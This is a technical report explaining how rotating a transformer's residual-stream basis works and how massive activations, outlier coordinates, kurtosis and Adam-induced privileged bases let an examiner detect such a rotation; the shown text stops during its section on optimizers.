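# Detecting that a transformer checkpoint's residual basis has been rotated

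## What does it mean to rotate a transformer's residual stream?

A checkpoint is the file, or set of files, that stores a neural network's weights, the numbers it has learned, at some point during training or at the end of it. This report is about checkpoints of transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Anyone who has a transformer checkpoint can multiply its matrices by a rotation in the right places and save a second checkpoint in which practically every number is different but which gives the same output for every prompt, up to rounding. Someone who receives a checkpoint of unknown history may want to know whether it has been rotated in this way, and the weights often contain enough evidence to tell.

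A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream, and each of its d positions is a coordinate. In Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096. The stream starts as a row from an embedding table. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, an output matrix called the head turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

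Each transformer block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. In a Llama-style block, five matrices read from the residual stream: the attention layer's query, key and value matrices, and the MLP's gate and up matrices. Two matrices write to it: the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix.

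Before each layer reads the stream, a normalization step called RMSNorm rescales it. RMSNorm divides all d numbers by their root mean square, then multiplies coordinate i by a learned factor gᵢ, the norm gain:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √(mean of the squares of h + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A model with L blocks has 2L + 1 of these gain lists, two per block and one before the head.

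### The recipe

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Q preserves all lengths and angles, and this definition includes reflections. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with RMSNorm between its layers computes the same thing in any rotated basis, a property it called computational invariance. We write the stream as a row vector h, so a matrix W acts on it as hW. Rotating a Llama-style model takes four steps.

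1. Fold the gains. Multiply row i of every matrix that follows a normalization step by gᵢ, then set the gains to 1. This only moves a multiplication from one place to the next, but it leaves a file full of gains equal to 1, which an examiner can notice.
2. Choose a rotation Q and multiply the embedding table by it.
3. Counter-rotate every matrix that reads the stream, by putting Qᵀ in front of it.
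4. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream, by putting Q behind it.

| Weights | Role | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding E | starts the stream | E Q |
| Query, key, value | read | Qᵀ diag(g) W |
| Attention output | writes | W Q |
| MLP gate, up | read | Qᵀ diag(g) W |
| MLP down | writes | W Q |
| Output head | reads | Qᵀ diag(g) W |
| All norm gains | rescale | 1 |

In the table, diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of the relevant gains. The rotation multiplies any biases in writing layers by Q and leaves those in reading layers unchanged. Some models use one matrix as both embedding table and head. Folding the final gain changes only the head, so the rotated file generally has to store two separate matrices.

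The rotation does not change the model's output. A token's stream starts as hQ instead of h, and normalization (with gains of 1) turns this into n(h)Q, where n(h) is the normalized h. The first reading matrix then computes n(h)Q · QᵀW, which equals the original model's n(h)W because QQᵀ cancels. The queries, keys and values are therefore unchanged, as is everything the attention layer derives from them, including rotary position embeddings, the scheme Llama models use to mark word order. The rotated writing matrix outputs the layer's contribution z as zQ, and hQ + zQ = (h + z)Q, so the stream is still the original stream in new coordinates. The same holds in every later layer, and the last QQᵀ cancels at the head.

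In a model with 32 blocks, rotating the residual stream changes all 224 block matrices, the embedding table and the head. It requires only matrix multiplication, with no training.

### Why the gains have to go first

RMSNorm without gains commutes with a rotation, meaning that rotating and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing and then rotating. This is because RMSNorm scales each vector by a factor that depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) proved the identity in *Privacy from Symmetry* with ε included, for any RMSNorm whose gain is one number shared by all coordinates.

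This is also why the matrix has to be orthogonal. A general invertible matrix would also cancel between a writing matrix and a reading matrix, but it would change the length of the stream in between. *DotResize* (2025), a method that narrows a model by merging neurons, starts from general invertible maps. It then uses a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal factor and a triangular one, because RMSNorm is compatible only with orthogonal maps.

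Gains that differ between coordinates spoil the argument. Two coordinates are enough to show it. Take

- a stream h = (7, 1), with root mean square √((49 + 1)/2) = 5,
- gains g = (2, 0.5),
- a reading matrix with a single column, (1, 1),
- the rotation Q = (1/√2) · [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

The original model normalizes h to (1.4, 0.2), applies the gains to get (2.8, 0.1), and reads out 2.9.

The correct method first folds the norm's gain into the column, giving (2, 0.5), and then counter-rotates the result to (1.768, 1.061). The rotated stream is hQ = (5.657, 4.243). Its root mean square is still 5, so it normalizes to (1.131, 0.849). The readout is 1.131 × 1.768 + 0.849 × 1.061 = 2.9, the same as before the rotation.

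If instead the gains stay unchanged and only the column is rotated, the column becomes (1.414, 0), the normalized stream after the gains is (2.263, 0.424), and the readout is 3.2. The rotated model needs Qᵀ diag(g) Q in place of the gains, which here is [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]]. The off-diagonal 0.75s mix the two coordinates, which per-coordinate multipliers cannot do. Had both gains been 2, the product would still have been diag(2, 2), and leaving the gains unchanged would have preserved the readout.

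The two streams still differ only by the rotation Q after a layer writes to them. If the layer adds (1, 3), the original stream becomes (8, 4). The rotated model adds (1, 3)Q = (2.828, −1.414) and gets (8.485, 2.828), which is (8, 4)Q.

The rotation in this example also makes the two coordinates similar in size, although one was seven times the other before. This change is what makes rotation interesting to an examiner.

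### Signed permutations, random rotations and Hadamard rotations

Some rotations work with the gains left in place. A signed permutation is a matrix with one nonzero entry, either +1 or −1, in each row and column, so it only reorders coordinates and flips some signs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that signed permutations are the only rotations that work this way if no two coordinates have the same gain in every normalization layer. To test this condition, Sweeney compared the stored gains in five public checkpoints from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Ties within a single layer were common, involving up to 345 coordinates, but no checkpoint had a pair of coordinates tied in every layer. In models like these, a rotation that mixes coordinates therefore requires folding the gains first, or an equivalent change to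 the normalization.

Signed permutations barely change a model's output in practice. Sweeney applied random ones to five RMSNorm models in 32-bit arithmetic, and the output scores moved by at most about 0.00013. But anything built separately for the old coordinates breaks unless it is changed to match. Sweeney tested this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights that specializes a model for one task, here judging the sentiment of sentences. The adapter scored 0.945 on the original model and 0.944 on the permuted one after the matching change to its own weights. When its weights were reordered but the sign flips were left out, it scored 0.523, about the same as the model without an adapter. A signed permutation also moves any coordinate with enormous values to another position without making those values smaller.

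From here on, a random rotation means one drawn uniformly from all orthogonal matrices (the Haar distribution). The usual way to generate one is to fill a d × d matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and make its columns orthogonal and of length one, with a convention for the signs. Nearly every entry is then nonzero, and each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. Specifying a rotation for d = 4,096 takes 8,386,560 independent numbers.

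A Hadamard rotation mixes just as thoroughly, but all its entries have the same magnitude, 1/√d. The Q of the example is the smallest one. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) describe in *QuaRot* how to build larger ones by repeated doubling. Each doubling arranges four copies of the matrix in a square, flips the sign of the bottom right copy and divides everything by √2. For d = 4,096, every entry is +1/64 or −1/64, so a huge value in one coordinate becomes 4,096 values, each 1/64 as large. When d is not a power of two, a known Hadamard matrix of some other size can supply the missing factor. For example, the width of Llama 3.2 3B is 3,072, or 256 × 12, and a Hadamard matrix of size 12 exists. Because of this structure, rotating one vector takes on the order of d·log₂(d) operations, about 49,000 for d = 4,096, compared with nearly 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary matrix.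 A randomized Hadamard rotation adds a random pattern of sign flips.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

Older models such as GPT-2 and OPT use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the d coordinates from each coordinate before rescaling. The mean is proportional to the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting it removes that component. LayerNorm therefore treats this direction differently from all the others, even when its gains are all equal.

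In the two-coordinate example, LayerNorm starts by centring (7, 1) to (3, −3), which the rotation takes to (0, 4.243). Rotating first gives (5.657, 4.243), and centring that gives (0.707, −0.707). The two results differ in direction and length. Even flipping signs disrupts LayerNorm unless all the signs flip together. When Sweeney flipped the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently, the output scores changed by as much as 105.8.

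The remedy is to subtract the mean earlier. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the embedding table and every writing matrix by M = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ, the matrix that subtracts the mean (11ᵀ is the d × d matrix of ones). Nothing with a nonzero mean then enters the stream, the subtraction inside LayerNorm has nothing left to do, and plain RMSNorm can take its place. LayerNorm also has a learned offset β, which needs somewhere to go. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLF-Q*, write out the rule: a reading layer with weights W and bias b gets the new weights diag(g)W and the new bias βW + b. After that the four-step recipe applies unchanged. (Someone who wanted to keep the mean subtraction could restrict the choice to rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place. That still allows free mixing of the other d − 1 dimensions.)

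### The MLP's inner neurons

The recipe does not rotate the MLP's inner neurons, which are the numbers the MLP computes between its reading and writing matrices. An MLP usually has more inner neurons than the stream has numbers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 14,336. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and such a function does not commute with mixing the neurons. For example, ReLU, the simplest common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) with the Q from before gives (0, 1.414), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

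One can reorder an MLP's neurons without changing the model's output, as long as the gate, up and down matrices all follow the same order. In a gated MLP, one can also scale up a neuron's weights in the up matrix and scale down its weights in the down matrix by the same factor. But rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the inner neurons compute, and an examiner can rely on this when comparing a suspect file with a known model.

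Within each attention head, *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al.) rotates the values and can undo the rotation in the output matrix because nothing nonlinear acts on the value vectors in between. For the MLP, it has to perform an extra Hadamard rotation while the model runs, after the nonlinearity and before the down matrix. That step is visible in the code that runs the model, but rotating the residual stream requires no such step.

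### Who rotates models, and why

The most common reason to rotate the residual stream is quantization, which means storing and computing with fewer bits per number. Four bits allow sixteen levels. If one coordinate holds values hundreds of times larger than the rest, levels spaced widely enough to cover those values will round most of the others to zero. Rotation spreads the large values across coordinates, so the levels can be closer together. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos and colleagues used randomized Hadamard rotations to run Llama 2 70B with weights, activations and attention cache all in 4 bits while keeping 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks.

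Later methods optimize the rotation. *SpinQuant* (2024) found that quantized models' scores on reasoning tasks varied by up to 13 points depending on which random rotation was used, so it learns the rotation instead. *OptRot*, by Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, looks for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the weights, which large outliers dominate. Outside language, *GLF-Q* applies Hadamard rotations to image models.

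Ashkboos and colleagues designed *SliceGPT* to compress models by deleting dimensions. They run sample text through the model and rotate the residual stream onto its principal components, so that the first coordinates carry most of the variation and the last ones carry little. They then delete the last ones, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy. They found that different blocks needed different rotations, so a sliced model needs an extra matrix between blocks to translate from one basis to the next, which makes it easy to recognize from its layout. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, also consider how strongly the output depends on each direction before removing it.

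Privacy is a newer motive, since a company may want to run a model on somebody else's server without showing that server its text. In the scheme of Yukhimchuk and colleagues, the client keeps the embedding table and the head, uploads rotated weights for everything in between, and sends rotated embeddings. Without the rotation, an attacker who compared what the server receives with the public embedding table had the right token among the top ten guesses more than 35% of the time. With it, the best attack they tried succeeded 1.3% of the time. They replace each list of gains with a single number, rather than folding the gains, and fine-tune the model to make up for the change. This raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4%. The protection is limited because a rotation doesn't change lengths, distances between vectors or attention scores.

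Rotation can also disguise a copied model. Someone who copies a model against its licence can alter the weights so that a simple comparison with the original fails, without reducing the model's quality. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, design a test with this kind of adversary in mind. They note that merely reordering a model's hidden units defeats tests that compare weights position by position. A full rotation goes further, because it mixes the old coordinates together instead of just moving them to new positions.

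People rotate checkpoints for many ordinary reasons, so a rotated checkpoint is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. Whether a checkpoint has been rotated is also a separate question from whether it was copied from a particular model. A lab that trains its own model and applies a *QuaRot*-style rotation before release has copied nobody, while a firm that lightly fine-tunes Llama and sells the result under a new name has made a copy without rotating it. Testing for copying requires a second model for comparison. Zhu and colleagues make the question precise by asking whether the two models started training from independently drawn random weights. Under this definition, models with separate random starts count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

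Every checkpoint is a rotated version of countless equivalent ones, so "rotated" can only mean rotated away from the basis in which the model was trained. The model's outputs can't reveal such a rotation because they are the same in every basis, and so is the training loss, which depends only on the outputs. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to design new training algorithms. Detecting a rotation from a single file therefore requires that ordinary training leave some structure along the original axes that a random basis would not have.

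## Which marks of a preferred basis do trained models show?

Ordinary training gives most language models a preferred basis, which researchers call a privileged basis, especially when the models are trained with the Adam optimizer. A few coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from the rest, and an examiner can find them by running the model on a sentence or, in many cases, by inspecting the weights alone.

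### Massive activations

The most obvious mark is a few enormous activations in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations were huge, and the largest was about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median magnitude.

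They define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the residual stream at one depth, for the whole input). The values below come from one hidden state per model.

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
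| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,014.5; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

Massive activations appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, but the tokens that carry them depend on the model. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token does, while in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or newline does too. In Mixtral they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

The values are also nearly constant. Over 100 long texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged 1,277.5 in magnitude, with a standard deviation of 14.6. The model depends on these values but not on their small variations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its average accuracy on standard tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When the four were instead set to their average values, accuracy was 68.94%. Fine-tuning a model for chat largely preserved the values' positions and sizes.

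The ratio to the median matters more to an examiner than the threshold of 100, because RMSNorm divides out the overall scale of the stream. Someone could multiply everything written to the stream by ten and get practically the same model.

Newer models mostly show the same mark. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open checkpoints from eight families on 5,000 texts totaling about 19.5 million tokens. Twenty of the 24 met the definition when the median was taken over the coordinates of a single token. The peak was 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 696,320 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Peaks can also grow during training. In successive checkpoints of Ling-mini, they rose from 7,648 to 10,240.

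One of the four exceptions, Qwen2.5-1.5B, does have large coordinates. Its peak is 7,968, but the median magnitude in that token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570. The other three are Qwen3.5 models with much smaller peaks, and they affect the error rate of any test.

### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call massive activations spikes and list five properties that recur across models and prompts:

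- spikes occur only in the intermediate layers,
- they occupy only a few coordinates,
- those coordinates spike together,
- the ratios between them stay almost fixed,
- only a few tokens have them.

The first property arises because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. One or two early layers write huge values into the spike coordinates, and these values persist because the middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller there. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

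The table shows where this happens. The numbers here refer to whole transformer blocks, which papers often number as layers, so "MLP 2" is the MLP layer of the second block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead count attention and MLP layers separately.

| Model | Blocks | Layers that write the spikes | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP 2 | MLP 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP 4 | MLP 39, attention 40 |
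| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLP 4 and 5 | MLP 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | MLP 5 | MLP 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP 7 | MLP 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | MLP 7 | attention 40 |

The cancellation can be nearly exact. For the first token in Llama 3.1 8B, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports −300.5 in coordinate 788 in the early layers and +299.75 in the same coordinate in the last layer. A test of only the stack's final output could therefore miss the spikes.

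Chen and colleagues saw a sharp rise followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but a smoother rise with depth in Qwen3.5 and Gemma, where the peak is often in a late layer.

### How an MLP makes a spike

The MLPs in these models have a structure that can turn a modest input into a huge output. Let x be a token's normalized stream, with the norm gains folded into the weights. Each inner neuron i has a gate vector aᵢ, an up vector bᵢ and a weight wᵢₖ through which it writes to coordinate k. The MLP's output in coordinate k is

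outputₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ · SiLU(aᵢ·x) · (bᵢ·x)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B's spike-writing layer it has little effect on the tokens that spike. Leaving it out gives a quadratic form:

outputₖ ≈ Σᵢ wᵢₖ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) = xᵀUₖx, where Uₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ aᵢbᵢᵀ

Only the symmetric part of Uₖ affects the result. For spike coordinates, one eigenvalue λₖ of this symmetric part is far larger than the others. If s is the matching unit eigenvector and θ the angle between s and x, then

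outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s·x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives x a length of √d. With d = 4,096, a vector in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so the output is around λₖ. A vector at 60 degrees to s has a cos²θ of 1/4, so its output is 1,024 times λₖ. The same weights can therefore have little effect on most tokens and a very large effect on a few.

All the spike coordinates have nearly the same direction s. A token close to that direction produces spikes in all of them at once, and the relative sizes of the spikes depend only on the eigenvalues.

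The first token ends up close to s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by placing each token in a model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 tokens (99.77%) produced spikes. Across seven models, the share ranged from 98.40% to 99.93%, and most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely moved from their initial values. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention turns them towards s in a similar way.

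The gated MLP produces spikes efficiently, but spikes also form without it. The same team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, varying only this component. The largest activation was 3,818 with the usual gated MLP, 3,369 with an older ungated design, 688 with a single linear layer in place of the MLP, and 637 with attention layers only. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to make spikes unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected part of the stream for their answer. The spike formed again inside the protected part, in a fixed coordinate at the first token.

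### Marks in the weights

An examiner can look for the amplifier without running the model. The Frobenius norm of Uₖ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how strongly an MLP can drive coordinate k. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found exceptionally large norms at exactly the spike coordinates, and only in the layers that write or cancel the spikes. In Llama 3 8B, the norms stand out at coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062.

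Building a separate d × d matrix for every coordinate would be slow, but the norms follow from inner products between neurons:

‖Uₖ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ (aᵢ·aⱼ)(bᵢ·bⱼ)

The products in brackets do not depend on k, so one table of them per MLP serves all d coordinates.

A simpler check uses only the down matrix, where spike coordinates have a few abnormally large entries linked to neurons whose gate and up vectors are almost parallel. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Zhao and colleagues compared the largest entry with the average entry in each column of LLaMA2-7B's weight matrices. The extreme ratios were concentrated in the down matrices of the second block and the last two blocks. The coordinates with outlying weights always matched those with outlying activations, and they include 1415 and 2533, the two that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found by running the model.

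*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) looks for outlier coordinates in attention matrices. For each coordinate, it computes the length of the vector of weights that read it, in the query, key and value matrices, or write to it, in the attention output matrix. It flags a coordinate if this length is more than four standard deviations above the matrix's mean, and calls the coordinate persistent if it is flagged in at least three layers. If the lengths were Gaussian, a matrix with 4,096 coordinates would produce about 0.13 flags by chance. Flags on the same coordinate in three layers would be very unlikely if the layers were also independent.

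Norm gains sometimes show a preferred basis too. In LLaMA2-13B, coordinate 2100 has both a massive activation and an outlier gain. Folding the gains into the adjacent weight matrices removes this evidence from the gains.

### Outlier feature dimensions

Some coordinates are large on many tokens but never reach the thousands. Dettmers and colleagues described these outlier feature dimensions in 2022, while working on 8-bit quantization. As Sun, Chen and colleagues applied their definition, a coordinate qualifies if, in more than 90 of 100 texts, its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens.

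LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier-feature coordinates and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them is a massive-activation coordinate. The two phenomena are therefore separate pieces of evidence. A search for outlier features can miss massive activations, because a coordinate that is huge on one token in a thousand does not meet the requirement of being large on at least 6% of tokens.

Papers define outlier coordinates differently and measure them in different places. Raman and colleagues call a coordinate a channel-wise outlier if its mean is more than four standard deviations above the average of the whole activation matrix and its own standard deviation is below 1/3. They found that the number of these outliers rises sharply at the first normalization step and traced the increase to the norm gains. Replacing the relevant gains with the average gain reduced the number of outliers.

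A rotation test should count outliers in the residual stream before normalization, because someone can fold the gains without rotating anything. Folding changes the output of the normalization step, and hence the number of outliers there, but leaves the residual stream itself unchanged.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis condenses all this into one number per token and layer. Let h be a token's residual stream after a given layer and m the mean of its d coordinates. Then

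κ = [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)⁴] / [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − m)²]²

Kurtosis (κ) uses fourth powers, which give extreme coordinates far more weight than squares do. A Gaussian has κ = 3. Many software packages and papers report excess kurtosis, which is κ − 3 and therefore 0 for a Gaussian, so a threshold is meaningless unless its convention is stated. The values below are κ, without the subtraction. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves κ unchanged. κ is largest when only one coordinate is nonzero, where it is close to d, the number of coordinates.

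If two coordinates with values p and q dwarf the rest, the formula reduces to

κ ≈ d · (p⁴ + q⁴) / (p² + q²)²

so only the ratio of the two matters. The early-layer values that Raman and colleagues measured on the first token give the following estimates.

| Model | d | Two largest values | Coordinates | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | −328; −303 | 588, 1016 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | −300.5; −275 | 788, 1384 | 2,060 |
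| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | −9,057; −5,757 | 458, 2570 | 2,110 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 5,120 | −1,211; −708 | 4743, 2100 | 3,180 |

The slightly different sizes that Sun, Chen and colleagues reported for LLaMA2-13B give a κ of 3,070. Any further large coordinate lowers κ, so these estimates are on the high side. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B had a third spike as large as its second, κ would be about 1,380, still hundreds of times the Gaussian value. Qwen2.5's largest spike is about thirty times as large as Llama 3.1's, yet the two models have almost the same κ.

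κ is much lower on tokens without spikes, but outlier features can still raise it well above 3. For example, if ten of a token's 4,096 coordinates have magnitude 6 and the rest are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3, κ is about 100.

Averaging κ over tokens hides the differences between them. If one token in a hundred has κ = 2,060 and the rest have κ = 3, the mean is about 24 and the median is 3. A test should therefore report κ for the first token separately.

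### A contradiction about Llama 3.1 8B

Leaving out the first token can make the largest mark disappear. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), a study of how 25 models represent words and their grammatical forms, reports the largest activations in several of them. Activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a model labelled Llama-3-8B, they reached only 30 to 40, and only in the final layers.

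Their list of model files shows that this was Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Raman and colleagues found values of −300.5 and −275. Both values occur at the first token, in coordinates 788 and 1384, whose weight norms stand out in the closely related Llama 3 8B.

The most likely explanation is the choice of tokens. Li and Subramani recorded the stream only at the words they were studying, which in English were nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker in the first position, so no studied word can appear there. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no such marker by default, so the first word of a sentence can have the spike. If so, both measurements are right, and 30 to 40 is the maximum for ordinary words in Llama 3.1 8B.

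Other statistics also vary between models. Li and Subramani needed one principal component to account for 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 2,051 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This difference alone does not show that only the Qwen model has a privileged basis.

The BOS marker's effect on massive activations varies by model. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B show massive activations only when the marker is present. Gemma 3 models show them either way, but they are much smaller without the marker. *House of Cards* (2024) found that a marker at the start of the input removes the massive activations from the first punctuation mark in Mistral-7B. In Llama 2, massive activations appear at the first position, whatever token is there.

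### Tokens, layers and prompts for a test

A test should include the first token and run each prompt with and without the BOS marker. It should keep separate figures for the first token, punctuation and all other tokens.

The examiner should record the raw residual stream after every block. The middle blocks are the most informative in models with a plateau, but the peaks in Gemma and Qwen3.5 come late, so recording only the middle blocks is risky.

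A few short sentences containing full stops and newlines are enough to check for spikes, because almost any first token triggers them. Detecting outlier features takes more text, and the Dettmers criterion assumes about 100 samples. Peak sizes are fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 of their 5,000 texts for four models, the standard deviation of the peak was at most 10.1% of its mean. It also helps to record which coordinates stand out on each prompt, because a genuine spike appears in the same few coordinates whatever the text.

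## Why does training with Adam single out coordinates?

An optimizer updates a model's weights using gradients, the derivatives of the training loss with respect to those weights. Adam, the usual choice for language models, gives each weight its own step size, so the result of training depends on the coordinate system even where the architecture treats all directions alike. Experiments that change only the optimizer suggest that Adam is the main reason outliers line up with coordinates, although normalization and attention also contribute.

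### Adam's step in two coordinates

Write gᵢ for the gradient of weight i (in earlier sections g was a norm gain). Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight against its gradient, with the same learning rate η for all of them:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · gᵢ

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mᵢ ← β₁ · mᵢ + (1 − β₁) · gᵢ

vᵢ ← β₂ · vᵢ + (1 − β₂) · gᵢ²

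wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the two averages, corrected for starting at zero. The constants β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) control how slowly the weight on old gradients decays, and ε is a tiny constant.

Suppose the gradient g is (7, 1) and the rotation is Q = (1/√2) · [[1, 1], [1, −1]] from the earlier example. On the first step, m̂ᵢ equals gᵢ and v̂ᵢ equals gᵢ², so Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The table omits the common factor −η.

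| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Step for gradient (7, 1) | (7, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Step for rotated gradient (5.657, 4.243) | (5.657, 4.243) | (1, 1) |
| The second step, rotated back | (7, 1) | (1.414, 0) |

SGD makes the same move whether or not the coordinates are rotated first. In a two-weight example, Adam moves both weights equally in one case and only the first weight in the other. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) attributes this difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, since squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Signed permutations are the exception, because squaring removes the signs and the entries can be reordered before or after squaring with the same result.

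Adam's later steps depend on how noisy each weight's gradient is. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 0.1, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. Adam's typical step is then about (0.10, 0.99), so the second weight moves about ten times as fast. In coordinates rotated by Q, both gradients are equally noisy, and the step, rotated back, is about (0.14, 0.14). Adam therefore greatly amplifies a small but consistent gradient only when that gradient doesn't share its coordinates with much noise.

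An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if starting from rotated weights always leads to the rotated version of the same result. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, proved that SGD has this property, while Adam is equivariant only when the change of coordinates is a reordering. (Singh's argument adds sign flips.)

Initial weights in the residual stream are usually independent Gaussian numbers, whose distribution is the same in every rotated basis. If each normalization layer also has a single gain and the optimizer is equivariant, training is as likely to produce any rotated version of the final model as the original. Coordinates then differ from random directions only by chance, so something in training has to break the symmetry for outliers to line up with a coordinate axis more often than chance would allow.

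An optimizer that depends on the basis doesn't necessarily make a few coordinates very large. It could affect training in other ways, so it takes experiments to show that Adam produces them.

### Ruling out the other suspects

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts with a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in a test batch of 128 sequences. Randomly rotating the activations reduced their kurtosis from far above 3 to almost exactly 3.

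They then went through the possible causes. One was LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. They replaced it with a version that does neither. The new model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large values in their own coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rotating the trained model. On average, rotation slightly raised its test loss from about 3.02 nats, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

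That left the possibility that rounding matters during training. The team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In the "shared rotation" model, all layers used the same rotation, so they still computed in a common basis, but it differed from the stream's. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached practically the same loss as the baseline, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3.

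The shared-rotation model still had outliers, however. In the layers' common basis, just before the MLP's up matrix, the tails were about as heavy as in an ordinary model. With independent rotations, the tails there were small. Outliers thus line up with the axes of the weight matrices, which are the axes Adam works in, and large outliers form only when many layers share the same axes.

Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam by elimination, because it was the strongest basis-dependent operation left, but they said they could not rule out some other mechanism. They did not train a model with a different optimizer.

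### Changing the optimizer

When a 12-million-parameter model is trained on simple children's stories with Adam, its excess kurtosis climbs past 100. When the same model is trained using SGD with momentum (a running average of gradients, without Adam's division), it stays at about 0. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the model had to be small.

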